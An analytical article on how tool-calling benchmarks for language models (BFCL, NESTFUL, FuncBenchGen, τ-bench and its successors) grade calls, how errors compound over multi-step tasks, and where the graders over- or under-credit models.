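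These last changes can introduce mistakes. The order of search terms doesn't matter, but reversing a latitude and a longitude changes the meaning. A similarity score could also accept "16 June" for "15 June". Agarwal and colleagues tested their checker with unit tests, a manual review of random answers, and an LLM judge (a language model used as a grader). But they also describe such judges as unreliable on tool calls, because the judges often overlooked slightly wrong values. So perhaps some of the 67 answers should have failed.

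Their claim that BFCL's checker ignores only differences between upper and lower case when comparing text also conflicts with the code, since the copy in llama-stack removes spaces and some punctuation too. Their example of a timestamp that fails because it lacks a final "Z" would fail under either rule.

Errors in the reference answers also cause false negatives. BFCL's release notes from 2024 and early 2025 list more than a dozen corrections to questions and accepted answers, one of which changed "reigion" to "region". Before that fix, a model that spelled the word correctly would have lost the point. The live questions went through several rounds of revision in the same period, so scores from different months are not strictly comparable. Other datasets have the same problem. Agarwal and colleagues changed 27% of the entries in ConFETTI, mostly because a request gave a date without a year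 and the reference assumed one.

### Wrong answers that the checker accepts

The code removes punctuation from every text argument. According to a comment in the code, this keeps a model from losing points for writing "April 1 2024" instead of "April 1, 2024", but the rule also applies to arguments in which punctuation matters.

In `refund(order_id="O917", amount=18)`, the model has dropped the hyphen from O-917. The checker reduces both the model's order number and the reference's to `o917`, so the call passes. A shop that stores the order as O-917 and looks for an exact match would find nothing, and Ana would get an error instead of her refund. Similarly, the checker accepts `ana@examplecom` as a match for `ana@example.com`, though no customer has the address without the dot.

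Other calls would run without an error but return the wrong answer. Suppose a function takes a formula as text and the reference is `x**2`, Python for x squared. The checker strips this to `x2`, and does the same to `x*2`, `x/2` and `x-2`, so it accepts all of them. An executable test with an exact match would catch the mistake if the formulas gave different results.

It is unclear how often models make these errors. Agarwal and colleagues found only six answers to BFCL questions that the original checker accepted and theirs rejected. But their checker also ignores punctuation in text, so both checkers would miss the hyphen in O-917. The low count therefore does not show that such errors are rare.

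### Knowing when not to call, and writing in another format

The irrelevance questions test whether a model refrains from calling a function when none fits the request, which cannot be tested with a reference call. For example, if a user asks for the weather and the only available function is `refund`, the model should reply without calling it. The usual mistake is to call a real function that does not suit the request. Abdelaziz and colleagues treat the score as an inverse measure of hallucination, but this mistake is not a hallucination in Gorilla's sense.

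Some models wrote calls accurately but often wrote one when none was appropriate. In the June 2024 figures, Gorilla OpenFunctions v2 scored 89.38% on matching but only 61.25% on irrelevance, and Command R+ scored 83.60% and 54.17%. Mistral Large showed the opposite pattern, with 64.73% on matching and 84.17% on irrelevance.

A high irrelevance score can also come from failure, because the grader passes any answer that has no call it can parse, whatever the answer says. A model that wrote a broken call to `refund` in answer to the weather question would get the point, as would a model that never called anything. The live set partly offsets this with a small "relevance" category, in which the model has to make a call, but any call that the grader can parse passes, even if the function or arguments are wrong.

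Patil and colleagues announced a test of format sensitivity in July 2025, as part of the fourth version of BFCL. Some models take the benchmark through their provider's built-in interface for function calling, while others receive the schemas as ordinary text and have to write the call in the format the prompt requests. For the second group, a single score combines the ability to choose the right call with the ability to follow the notation. By using several formats, the new test can show how much the score depends on the notation.

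*Notation Matters* shows roughly how to run such an experiment. It used about 2,040 BFCL tasks, including multi-turn ones, and varied both the schema format and the required answer format. The prompt explained each format and included a template. The program then parsed the model's entire response strictly in the required format, so a correct call could fail if the model wrote a sentence of explanation before it.

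The checker in llama-stack has a similar limitation. It parses calls as Python code, so if a model answers a simple question with a correct `refund` call in JSON, the checker finds no call and marks the answer wrong. It would mark the same text correct on an irrelevance question.

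## How errors accumulate over a sequence of calls

A model that writes single calls well can still fail a long task, because each call is another chance to make a mistake. Simple arithmetic gives a first estimate of how quickly the chance of success falls as the number of calls grows. The estimate changes greatly if the model can notice and fix its mistakes, but some grading methods cannot detect these fixes.

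### The simple model and its assumptions

Suppose that each call succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before it. The chance that all n calls succeed is then

P(all n calls succeed) = pⁿ

With p = 0.95, all three calls of the refund task succeed 86% of the time, but a sequence of ten calls succeeds only 60% of the time.

This treats every error as final. Suppose instead that the model catches and fixes a share r of its errors before they do any harm. The rate per step becomes

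q = p + (1 − p)r

and the whole sequence succeeds with probability qⁿ. With p = 0.95 and r = 0.6, q is 0.98, and ten calls succeed 82% of the time.

| Repair rate r (p = 0.95) | 3 calls | 10 calls | 20 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.61 |

A step has an uncorrected error with probability (1 − p)(1 − r), where p is the probability that the call is correct and r is the probability that the model corrects an error. Halving the share of errors left uncorrected therefore lowers this probability as much as halving the error rate.

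The formula pⁿ assumes that errors are independent, but errors in the same run often share a cause. A model that misreads the `refund` schema as requiring amounts in cents will get every refund wrong, and checking its work may not help if it repeats the misreading. When errors cluster, more tasks can succeed than pⁿ predicts. If a model gets every call right in half of all tasks and 90% of calls right in the other half, its average single-call accuracy is 95%. It completes 67% of ten-call tasks, compared with the 60% that the formula gives.

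Arguments in later calls depend on the results of earlier ones. If the model looks up the wrong customer, the orders it retrieves and the refund it issues will be wrong too, even if it makes no further mistakes. Any repair has to go back to the first wrong value. The chance of a perfect sequence is the product of each call's chance of success given that all earlier calls were right. A benchmark of short, self-contained requests does not measure those chances.

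A single repair rate hides the difference between errors that produce a message and errors that don't. A model can correct a refund that the shop rejects as too large, but it gets no warning when it refunds the wrong order.

### What long tasks imply about repair

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that models can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. This horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers.

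Human hours do not translate directly into a number of calls. Suppose that every five minutes of human work contains one step that the model could get wrong, so a 27-hour task has 324 steps. With p = 0.95 and no repair, the chance of completing it would be about 6 in 100 million. To succeed half the time, the model can leave a harmful error in only about 0.2% of steps. That means repairing about 96% of its errors if p is 0.95, or about 79% if p is 0.99.

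So the models must make very few errors per step, repair most of their errors, or make many harmless ones. The horizon alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations. Repair is probably a large part of the explanation, because software tasks give a model many ways to find its mistakes. For example, it can run the program, read the error message and try again.

The exact horizon is uncertain, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. If the 27-hour horizon were lowered by that factor, to about 12 hours, a model with p = 0.95 would still have to repair about 90% of its errors under the same illustrative assumption.

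Task length is also a poor guide to the number of chances to fail. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. If the rate of error per minute were constant, a model that completed 90% of two-minute tasks would complete about 21% of half-hour tasks. The results do not fit that prediction, so pⁿ fails here if n is the number of minutes of human work.

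A model can repair an error only if something shows that the result is wrong, and many kinds of work provide no such sign. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the same METR update included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. A lack of feedback could explain this, but the models may just be worse at this kind of work.

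*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's data with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If those comparisons are sound, the high repair rates implied by METR's tasks do not carry over to much of everyday research work.

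### Sequences written without feedback

Some tests rule out repair by asking for the whole sequence at once. *Beyond APIs* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this with physical tools such as saws and planes. Each of its 2,510 questions combines an instruction with a picture of a workshop, kitchen or similar place, and the model has to list the tools for the job in a workable order. Nobody carries out the plan, so the model gets no feedback on whether its first choice was sensible.

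The model picked a correct first tool 54–57% of the time regardless of the list's length, but it got the whole list right in 34.5% of questions with two tools and only 0.5% of those with six or more. The text attributes these results to Gemini-3.1-Pro, but the figure's caption attributes them to Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking. The text must be right, because Gemini's first-tool rate over all questions is 55.83%, which is within the reported range, while Qwen's is 40.50%.

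If every tool were as hard to choose as the first, pⁿ would give about 31% for two tools, close to the measured rate. It would give 3% for six tools and about 0.9% for eight, both higher than the measured 0.5%. Later choices therefore seem to be harder than the first, or the grading becomes stricter as the list grows.

The grading probably accounts for part of the drop in scores. An exact match allows no extra tools, and Gemini's overall score rises from 20.96% to 32.12% when extra tools are accepted. People can also reasonably disagree about which tools a job needs, and a longer list leaves more room for disagreement. When one member of the research team answered 100 of the questions, their answers matched the reference on only 38%, or 75% in fields they knew very well.

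*NESTFUL* (Basu, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2024) ran the sequences that models wrote, so matching and execution can be compared on the same tasks. It has 1,415 mathematical word problems, averaging 5.1 calls each, and 446 programming tasks, averaging 2.1. The model writes all the calls in advance and labels each result, so that a later call can use an expression such as `$var_1.result$` in place of a value that does not exist yet. As Popescu and colleagues explain, the model has to select the right field of an earlier result as well as the right function.

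In one problem, an artist paints a circle on a square poster with sides of 3.4 feet. The circle covers half the poster, and the question asks for its radius. The reference sequence has four calls:

square_area(3.4) → divide by 2 → divide by π → square root

The answer is 1.3564 feet. A model that divides by π and then by 2 gets the same answer, but its second and third calls do not match the reference.

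GPT-4o, an older model, matched the complete reference sequence on 28% of tasks and reached the correct answer on 60% when the program ran its calls. It therefore got the right answer on at least 32% of tasks with calls that did not match the reference sequence. Measuring how errors accumulate by the matching score alone would count all of these tasks as failures.

Mismatches also cluster strongly in NESTFUL's results. GPT-4o's partial score, which credits individual calls, was 38%. If each call matched independently at that rate, about 4% of tasks would match completely. The actual figure was 28%, so most of the matching calls came from sequences that were correct throughout. Two likely reasons are that some tasks are much easier than others and that one departure from the reference can change the calls after it.

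A few models instead matched the complete reference sequence more often than they reached the correct answer. With three examples in its prompt, xLAM-8x22b-fc-r matched 17% of complete sequences but reached the correct answer on only 6% of tasks. Running the same calls as the reference should give the reference answer, so the matching probably doesn't check something that affects execution, such as the labels that connect the calls.

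### Errors that run without a message

In *Towards Reliable Benchmarking*, Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues (2025) built a test in which models receive the result of each call but no warning when they make a mistake. Their program, FuncBenchGen, generates new functions for every test, so no model can have seen them in training. The functions have meaningless names such as `func_yep`, and each returns one three-digit number. The model starts with some known values and has to work out a target value.

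The model must work out which functions feed into which others. The schemas give a type and subtype for each input and output, and one function's output can feed another's input if their types and subtypes match. A function returns the right number only if all its inputs are right. Otherwise, it returns a random wrong number that looks like any other result. The model can call functions until it gives an answer, up to twice the minimum number of calls.

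| Required calls | GPT-5 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72.5% | 46.5% | 12.0% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 14.4% | 2.2% |
| 20 | 15.0% | 6.0% | 0.2% |

These models are more than a year old, and current ones would probably do better. GPT-5's results are still useful for checking the simple model. Its success rate on tasks with five calls corresponds to p = 0.94. At that rate it would complete 53% of tasks with ten calls and 28% of those with twenty, well above its actual scores. Its scores on the longer tasks correspond to about 0.91 per call, so each call was somewhat harder in longer tasks.

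Difficulty depends on how the calls are connected as well as how many there are. With ten required calls, GPT-5 succeeded nearly 90% of the time when the other nine functions all fed directly into the last one, but less than 30% of the time when the longest chain of dependent calls had between four and eight links. A formula that uses only p and n gives the same prediction for both arrangements. Tasks also became much harder when they included extra functions that could accept values from the solution but were not part of it.

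Maekawa and colleagues logged every call and sorted the errors by type. GPT-5 made 6,054 errors, and none involved a function that did not exist or the wrong number of inputs, so a check of function names and argument counts would have caught none of them. In 79.6% of the errors, GPT-5 supplied a value for something it had not yet worked out. In the other 20.4%, it used the wrong value for something it had already obtained.

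GPT-5's successful runs used slightly more calls than necessary, for example an average of 11.5 when ten were enough. Maekawa and colleagues treat the extra calls as inefficiency. Some may have been repairs, since a model that suspects a value is wrong has to call the function again, but the averages don't show how many.

A small change to the harness raised GPT-5's success rate on tasks with five required calls from 62.5% to 81.3%. After each call, the program returned the new value and a list of all values so far, including any wrong ones. The list repeated information already in the conversation. Under the simple model, the success rate per call rose from about 0.91 to 0.96, equivalent to fixing a little over half of the errors. The described design implies 80 tasks per condition, so the true gain could plausibly be from about 5 to 32 percentage points. Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen3 gained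 little or did slightly worse.

### Separating earlier mistakes from the difficulty of each step

A low score late in a sequence can have two causes. The step itself may be hard, perhaps because the conversation has become long, or the model may be using a value it got wrong earlier. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes by testing the same steps in two ways.

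In the teacher-forced test, the benchmark supplies a correct history up to the step in question, whatever the model would have done. In the free-running test, the model continues from its own earlier calls and their results. The measurements are:

- p_t, the share of correct steps after a correct history
- g_t, the share of correct steps in the model's own run
- L_t = 1 − g_t/p_t, the propagation loss, or the share of p_t that disappears when the model has to live with its earlier mistakes

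The tasks are artificial, which gives exact control over their length. Each tool multiplies its input by one hidden number, adds another, and returns the remainder after division by a fixed number. The model chooses the next tool using a rule that depends on whether the current value is odd or even, then copies that value into the call.

In an invented example, tool A multiplies its input by 3 and adds 7, tool B multiplies its input by 5 and adds 2, and the rule assigns even values to A and odd values to B. Starting from 12, the correct first call is A(12), which returns 43, an odd number, so the next call is B(43). A model that wrongly starts with B(12) gets 62 instead, and everything after that differs from the reference.

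Noorain and colleagues tested models on sequences of 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8 steps through a free hosting service. Both tests allowed the same number of retries within a step. The largest sample came from llama-3.1-8b, a small open model. The last column of the table gives the simple model's prediction for g, which is the average of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ for a sequence of n steps. This column is not from the paper.

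| Depth (steps) | Tasks | p | g | L, with 89% interval | g predicted by pⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.000 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 60 | 0.692 | 0.592 | 0.145 (0.082–0.222) | 0.585 |
| 4 | 65 | 0.600 | 0.365 | 0.391 (0.311–0.474) | 0.326 |
| 6 | 65 | 0.572 | 0.179 | 0.686 (0.607–0.766) | 0.215 |
| 8 | 23 | 0.543 | 0.174 | 0.680 (0.574–0.772) | 0.147 |

Each rate is an average over all the steps in tasks of a given depth. At depth 6, the model got 57.2% of steps right after a correct history but only 17.9% in its own runs. Earlier mistakes therefore reduced its accuracy by about 69% in relative terms. The loss at depth 1 is zero by design, because a first step has no history and both tests use the same response.

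The teacher-forced rate also fell with depth, from 0.700 to 0.543, so longer tasks were somewhat harder even with a correct history. That decline is much too small to explain the fall in the free-running rate. The loss levels off between depths 6 and 8, where the sample is small, although the paper describes it as rising steadily with depth.

Noorain and colleagues also counted errors at each position in the six-step tasks. The free-running and teacher-forced tests both produced 21 errors at the first step. The free-running count then rose to 40, while the teacher-forced count stayed near 20. The paper attributes these counts to llama-3.1-8b, but they do not fit that model's results. With 65 tasks and at most 40 errors per step, the model's free-running rate would have been at least 0.43. The counts fit allam-2-7b, which completed 40 six-step tasks and had a loss of 0.684.

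The evidence for a large loss therefore comes from two small models, and one of them, allam-2-7b, is a weak example. It tended to apply the odd-or-even rule backwards, and Noorain and colleagues conclude that it was not really performing the task.

The other three models were at or near the ceiling, with teacher-forced rates from 0.865 to 1.000. One of them, qwen3.6-27b, made no errors in 298 free-running steps. Its propagation loss is therefore zero, but this result doesn't show how well it would cope with an error. Its true error rate could still be about 1% per step, which would cause most tasks with hundreds of steps to fail if the model repaired none of its errors.

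The position of an error also matters, because an error at the last step has no later steps to affect. At depth 4, llama-3.3-70b made six of its seven errors at the last step, so it appeared almost immune to propagation. At depth 6 its loss was 0.190 (interval 0.062 to 0.345), but this is based on only 12 tasks.

All 389 errors that occurred after a correct history were wrong tool choices. No model miscopied a value. The study therefore gives no information about steps where the model has to construct a difficult argument, such as the refund amount.

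### How a fixed reference hides recovery

Noorain and colleagues had also planned to estimate how often a model recovers from an error and how much an earlier error reduces accuracy, which they call severity. They define severity as 1 minus the ratio of accuracy after an error to accuracy after a correct history. Severity is 0 if earlier errors leave accuracy unchanged and 1 if the model never gets another step right after an error.

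The measured severity was exactly 1. None of the 869 steps that followed an earlier error were correct, and none of the 580 that had a further step after them led back to the reference sequence.

The scoring rule made this result almost inevitable. In the example with tools A and B, the model that starts with B(12) gets 62. If it then applies the rule correctly, it calls A(62), but the reference call is B(43). The model has not received 43 and cannot calculate it, because the numbers inside tool A are hidden. Correcting the mistake by calling A(12) one step late would count as another error, because the reference call at that step is B(43). The model can score again only by coincidence, with a chance of about 1 in 100,000 at each step.

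A model that often corrects itself and one that never does would therefore produce the same scores. Under this rule, the free-running rate is simply the teacher-forced rate multiplied by the chance that all earlier steps were correct:

g_t = p_t × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_(t−1))

This is the pⁿ model again, with a separate rate for each step. It also changes how to interpret the loss of 0.686, which mostly reflects how many steps came after an earlier error and contains almost no information about how well the model handled those steps.

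A statistical model can pass the usual technical checks and still give wrong estimates. Noorain and colleagues fitted a model with separate recovery rates for errors that produce a message and errors that run silently. The estimated severity was 0.92 for one language model and 0.73 for the other, although the true value under the scoring rule was exactly 1. The checks found nothing wrong because they test whether the calculation has converged, not whether the data are sufficient to determine severity.

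Noorain and colleagues fix this by scoring each call against the value the model actually holds. Under this rule, A(62) is correct because 62 is even and the model copied it accurately. They had saved every response, so they could rescore the old runs without calling the models again. Steps after a correct history got the same score under both rules, as they should.

| Model | Severity, fixed reference | Severity, value held | 89% interval |
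|---|---|---|---|
| llama-3.1-8b | 1.000 | 0.149 | 0.021–0.268 |
| allam-2-7b | 1.000 | 0.316 | 0.066–0.503 |

After an error, llama-3.1-8b still applied the rule correctly about 85% as often as after a correct history. Most of the apparent collapse in accuracy came from comparing its calls with values it could no longer reach. Earlier errors did make later calls somewhat less accurate, since both intervals exclude zero, but the intervals are wide. Continuing correctly is also unusually easy in these tasks because the model only has to copy a number from the previous result.

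Noorain and colleagues argue that the same problem affects any benchmark that compares calls with a fixed sequence the model cannot reconstruct. Their hidden numbers make this an extreme case, and they leave open how far the problem applies to ordinary tools. In the refund task, a model that tries O-881 and gets an error can recover by finding O-917 in the list of orders. A strict comparison by position would still mark the correct call as wrong because it comes one step late.

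When each call is scored against the value the assistant holds, a high score no longer implies that the task succeeded. Suppose that the assistant looks up the wrong customer instead of Ana, lists that person's orders, and correctly refunds the latest one. Only the first call is wrong under this rule, so two of the three calls count as correct, even though the shop has refunded someone else and Ana still has no refund.

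## Running the calls in a simulated environment and grading the result

State-based grading judges a run by the data it leaves behind, so a model that corrects its own mistake can still get credit. BFCL's multi-turn tasks, the τ-bench family, ToolSandbox and AppWorld all use some form of it. They differ in how much of the data they check and when, so the same run could pass one benchmark's checks and fail another's.

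### The parts of a simulated test

A simulated refund task needs a starting database, code for the three tools, a harness and a grader. The database could have a customers table and an orders table, with both of Ana's orders starting at a refunded amount of zero. The code for `refund` checks the amount against the order's total and then changes one number in the orders table. The harness loads a fresh copy of the database for every run, so one run can't affect the next. It also limits the number of steps, because a model might otherwise repeat a failing call forever.

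The grader also needs a target to compare with the final database. One way to make it is to copy the starting database and run only the calls that change data, which here is a single refund of $18.00 on O-917.

| What the model does | Refunded on O-881 | Refunded on O-917 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds Ana, lists her orders, refunds $18.00 on O-917 | $0 | $18.00 | Pass |
| Looks Ana up twice, lists her orders, tries to refund $42.50 on O-917, gets an error, refunds $18.00 | $0 | $18.00 | Pass |
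| Refunds O-917, then O-881 as well | $42.50 | $18.00 | Fail |
| Tells Ana that the refund is complete without calling `refund` | $0 | $0 | Fail |

The second run passes because neither the repeated lookup nor the failed refund changed any data.

Whether two results count as the same depends on what the database stores. The `refund` tool allows partial refunds, so a model could refund $9.00 twice. If the shop stores only a total for each order, this run passes. If it keeps a separate record of every refund, the final database has two records where the target has one, and the run fails even though Ana gets the same amount.

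Customer-service tests usually add a simulated user and a written policy. A language model plays Ana, following instructions not given to the tested model, and the policy sets out the shop's rules. These rules can change what the final database should contain. If the shop allows refunds only within 14 days and Ana's order is older, the database should stay unchanged, and the tested model fails the task if it issues any refund.

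Settings vary between studies, which makes scores hard to compare. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 as the customer and allowed the agent 30 actions per task, counting both calls and messages. *MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on model training, ran τ-bench's successor with Claude Opus 4.6 as the customer and a limit of 300 steps.

### BFCL V3: a check after every turn

The third version of the Berkeley leaderboard added conversations in which the model operates simulated systems, such as a file system, over several user messages. The documentation of an evaluation toolkit, EvalScope's *BFCL-v3*, describes two checks at the end of each turn:

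- The state check compares the simulated system's data with the expected data.
- The response check looks for the minimum set of calls that the turn requires, and ignores extra ones such as listing a folder twice.

The response check covers requests that only read data. Looking up a share price changes nothing, so a model that did nothing would pass the state check.

A turn ends when the model writes no valid call. If a turn runs past 20 steps, the harness stops the run and marks it as a failure.

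Checking every turn is stricter than checking only at the end. Suppose the model refunds O-881 in the first turn, Ana complains, and the model reverses that refund and refunds O-917 in the second. The final database could be correct, but the run would still fail because it failed the check after the first turn. In BFCL, the user's messages come from a fixed script, so Ana could complain about the wrong refund only if the script already included that complaint.

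The multi-turn set has 800 tasks, 200 in each of four variants. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) treats the variants as versions of the same underlying tasks and keeps all four together when it divides them into training and test sets. The set is therefore less varied than the number 800 suggests. Three of the variants make a base task harder:

- **Missing parameter.** The user leaves out a value that the model can't look up, as when Ana forgets her email address. The model should ask for it and wait.
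- **Missing function.** The harness withholds a tool such as `refund` at first and adds it in a later turn. Until then, the model should report that it can't do the job.
- **Long context.** The tools return far more data than the task needs, such as hundreds of orders instead of two. The prompts have almost the same average length as in the base tasks, according to EvalScope, so the extra text must come from the simulated systems.

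Wizwand's *Function Calling on BFCL Multi-turn V4* collects scores from April 2026 that show how much the variants matter. The fourth version of BFCL kept these tasks. The scored models are open, and none was among the strongest at the time.

| Model | Base | Missing function | Missing parameter | Long context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgenticQwen-30B-A3B | 60% | 52% | 29% | 55.5% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct | 58.5% | 47.5% | 35% | 54% |
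| Qwen3-32B | 50.5% | 43% | 30.5% | 33% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 47% | 14% | 28% | 45.5% |

Three of the four models did worst when a value was missing, probably because they guessed it or searched for it instead of asking. Qwen3-30B-A3B did worst when a function was missing, which suggests that waiting for a value and waiting for a tool are partly separate skills. An average over the four variants does not show this difference.

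In their 2025 paper on the leaderboard, Patil and colleagues reported that the best models excelled at single-turn calls but that memory, dynamic decisions and long tasks remained open problems. Multi-turn scores have since risen. GLM-4.6 scored 68.00% on the multi-turn tasks in the official leaderboard of 12 April 2026, as quoted by LLM Reference. LLM Stats' *BFCL_v3_MultiTurn* lists MiniMax M2.5 at 76.8% but compares only two models, so the best current score may well be higher.

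### τ-bench: a simulated customer and one final check

Yao and colleagues built τ-bench at Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents. It has 115 tasks at a simulated online shop and 50 at a simulated airline. The shop's database contains 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. For the shop tasks, the agent has 15 tools, seven of which change data. The customer has no tools and sees only the agent's messages.

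In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. If only one of the two is possible, Davis wants whichever saves more money, but also wants to know both amounts. The correct result is the return alone. The grade is a product of two numbers, each 0 or 1:

r = r_action × r_output

Here r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the target, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information. For Davis, the messages must contain the text "54.04" and "41.64". An agent that makes the right return but rounds the savings to whole dollars fails. Because the check only looks for this text, it would accept the right numbers with the wrong explanation.

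This grader does not check how the agent reached the result. In τ-bench, an agent can look up information freely and retry failed calls. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) is therefore too harsh in criticising it for requiring a single predetermined sequence of actions with no room to correct errors. But many successful changes are permanent. For example, the shop allows only one exchange per order, so an agent that exchanges the first of two items too early cannot exchange the second.

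The grading can also err in the opposite direction, because some violations don't change the data. The agent is supposed to get the customer's explicit consent before making a return. If it skips this step but returns the right item, it still gets full marks (r = 1). Yao and colleagues acknowledge this and describe r = 1 as possibly necessary but not sufficient for success.

Each task must also have exactly one correct outcome. If Davis's instructions did not name a payment method, the simulated customer could choose a different one in each run, and the final databases would differ. Yao and colleagues therefore ran every retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected the tasks it rarely or never solved. But 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known faults, according to *τ-bench (airline, original)*.

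In the first results, from June 2024, GPT-4o scored highest, with 61.2% on retail tasks and 35.2% on airline tasks. Yao and colleagues read one GPT-4o run for each retail task. Of the 40 failures, four came from mistakes in the customer's instructions. Among the other 36, about 55% involved a wrong argument or wrong information given to the customer, 25% a wrong decision about what the rules required, and 19% a request that the agent only partly completed. When an argument was wrong, GPT-4o had usually chosen the right type of call but filled in a wrong value.

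Removing the policy lowered GPT-4o's airline score from 33.2% to 10.8%, but its retail score only from 61.2% to 56.8%. The retail rules are close to common sense, so a good retail score is weak evidence that an agent can follow unfamiliar rules.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Agents often succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on the next, because both the agent and the simulated customer can word things differently each time. Two measures summarise repeated attempts:

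- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.
- pass^k ("pass hat k") is the chance that all k attempts succeed.

Researchers have long used pass@k for programming, where a developer can generate several solutions, test them and keep one that works. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for customer service, where each customer gets only one attempt. The two measures are the same for a single attempt.

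Suppose that an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times. The estimates for that task are

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

An agent might refund Ana correctly in attempts 1, 2 and 3 and fail in attempt 4. The four attempts form six pairs. Three of them (1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3) contain only successes, so pass^2 is 3/6 = 0.5. Every pair contains at least one success, so the same four attempts give a pass@2 of 1.

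Counting pairs gives an unbiased estimate of the chance of two successes. Squaring the observed success rate, which gives 0.75² ≈ 0.56, overestimates that chance on average, because lucky results raise the square more than equally unlucky ones lower it.

GPT-4o's pass^8 in retail was just under 25%. If it had the same 61.2% chance of success on every task, it would succeed eight times in a row only about 2% of the time. Its successes were therefore concentrated in tasks it could solve reliably, while it failed others often or always.

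### τ²-bench: a customer with tools

In τ-bench, the simulated customer can only talk, but a caller to technical support also has to do things, such as restart a phone or turn off airplane mode. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the customer has 30 tools for a simulated phone. The agent has 13 tools for the phone company's records but can't operate the phone, so it has to tell the customer what to do.

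Barres and colleagues generated the telecom tasks from small building blocks. Each block has functions that create a fault, fix it and check the result. For example, one block turns on airplane mode, which cuts off mobile data. The fix is to turn airplane mode off, and a check could confirm that the phone is connected. Combining the blocks gives 2,285 tasks, from which they chose 114. A program confirms that each task's checks pass after the complete solution and not before.

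The telecom grader uses only these checks and does not compare the whole database. An agent that restored the customer's mobile data but also changed an unrelated setting would pass unless a check covered that setting. *MAD-OPD* describes the official τ²-bench grader as an exact database match in all three domains, but that description does not fit the telecom design in Barres and colleagues' paper.

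In the first results, GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the telecom tasks, 74% of the retail tasks and 56% of the airline tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 49% of the telecom tasks. To separate the technical problem from the conversation, Barres and colleagues also removed the customer and gave the agent control of the customer's tools. GPT-4.1's score rose by 18 percentage points and o4-mini's by 25, so guiding the customer was a large part of the difficulty.

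The telecom tasks are now nearly useless for comparing strong models. JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2 both score 99.1% in Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom*, which is equivalent to failing one of 114 tasks.

### How reliable the simulated customers are

A simulated customer can also make mistakes, such as inventing an order number or changing its request, and the agent then fails even though it did nothing wrong. The benchmark papers report counts, made by reading conversations, of the errors that would prevent even a perfect agent from succeeding.

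| Domain | Conversations checked | With such an error |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench airline | 100 | 13% |
| τ-bench retail | 50 | 12% |
| τ²-bench telecom | 50 | 6% |
| τ³-bench banking | 194 | 2% |

Barres and colleagues attribute the simulated customer's lower error rate in telecom to its tools. When the agent asks whether airplane mode is on, the customer can check the phone instead of making up an answer. The later score of 99.1% means that fewer than 1% of runs failed, so the simulated customer must have been more reliable than the one in 2025, or the agents worked around its mistakes.

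Lu and colleagues reduced their simulated user's errors by changing its instructions. The first version contained only the user's goal, and the simulated user hallucinated information in 12.4% of 1,032 conversations. They then specified what information the user should and shouldn't have and added example dialogues, which lowered the rate to 6.97%. The share of conversations in which it failed to follow its instructions fell from 6.2% to 0.77%. The simulated user's total error rate was about 8% with each of three agents, so its errors probably had little effect on the agents' ranking.

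### τ³-bench: rules and tools hidden in documents

Sierra released τ³-bench on 18 March 2026. Harbor's *sierra-research/tau3-bench* (2026) lists 375 tasks in four domains. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes the new domain, a simulated bank with 97 tasks. Grading in this domain is again based on comparing the final database with a target.

The agent now starts with 14 tools and has to search 698 documents for the bank's rules, instead of receiving the complete policy and a full list of tools. Another 51 tools appear only in these documents, and the agent has to find a tool's name there before using it. Tasks need 9.5 calls on average and as many as 33.

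The order of the calls can determine whether a task succeeds. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a card payment and raise a credit limit, but the bank automatically rejects an increase while a dispute is pending. Many agents failed because they handled the requests in the order the customer gave them, even though each call could be correct on its own.

Scripted rules control the customer's behaviour at important moments. If the agent freezes all three of a customer's debit cards, for example, the customer may mention that one has just turned up in a jacket pocket. A language model writes the rest of the customer's side of the conversation.

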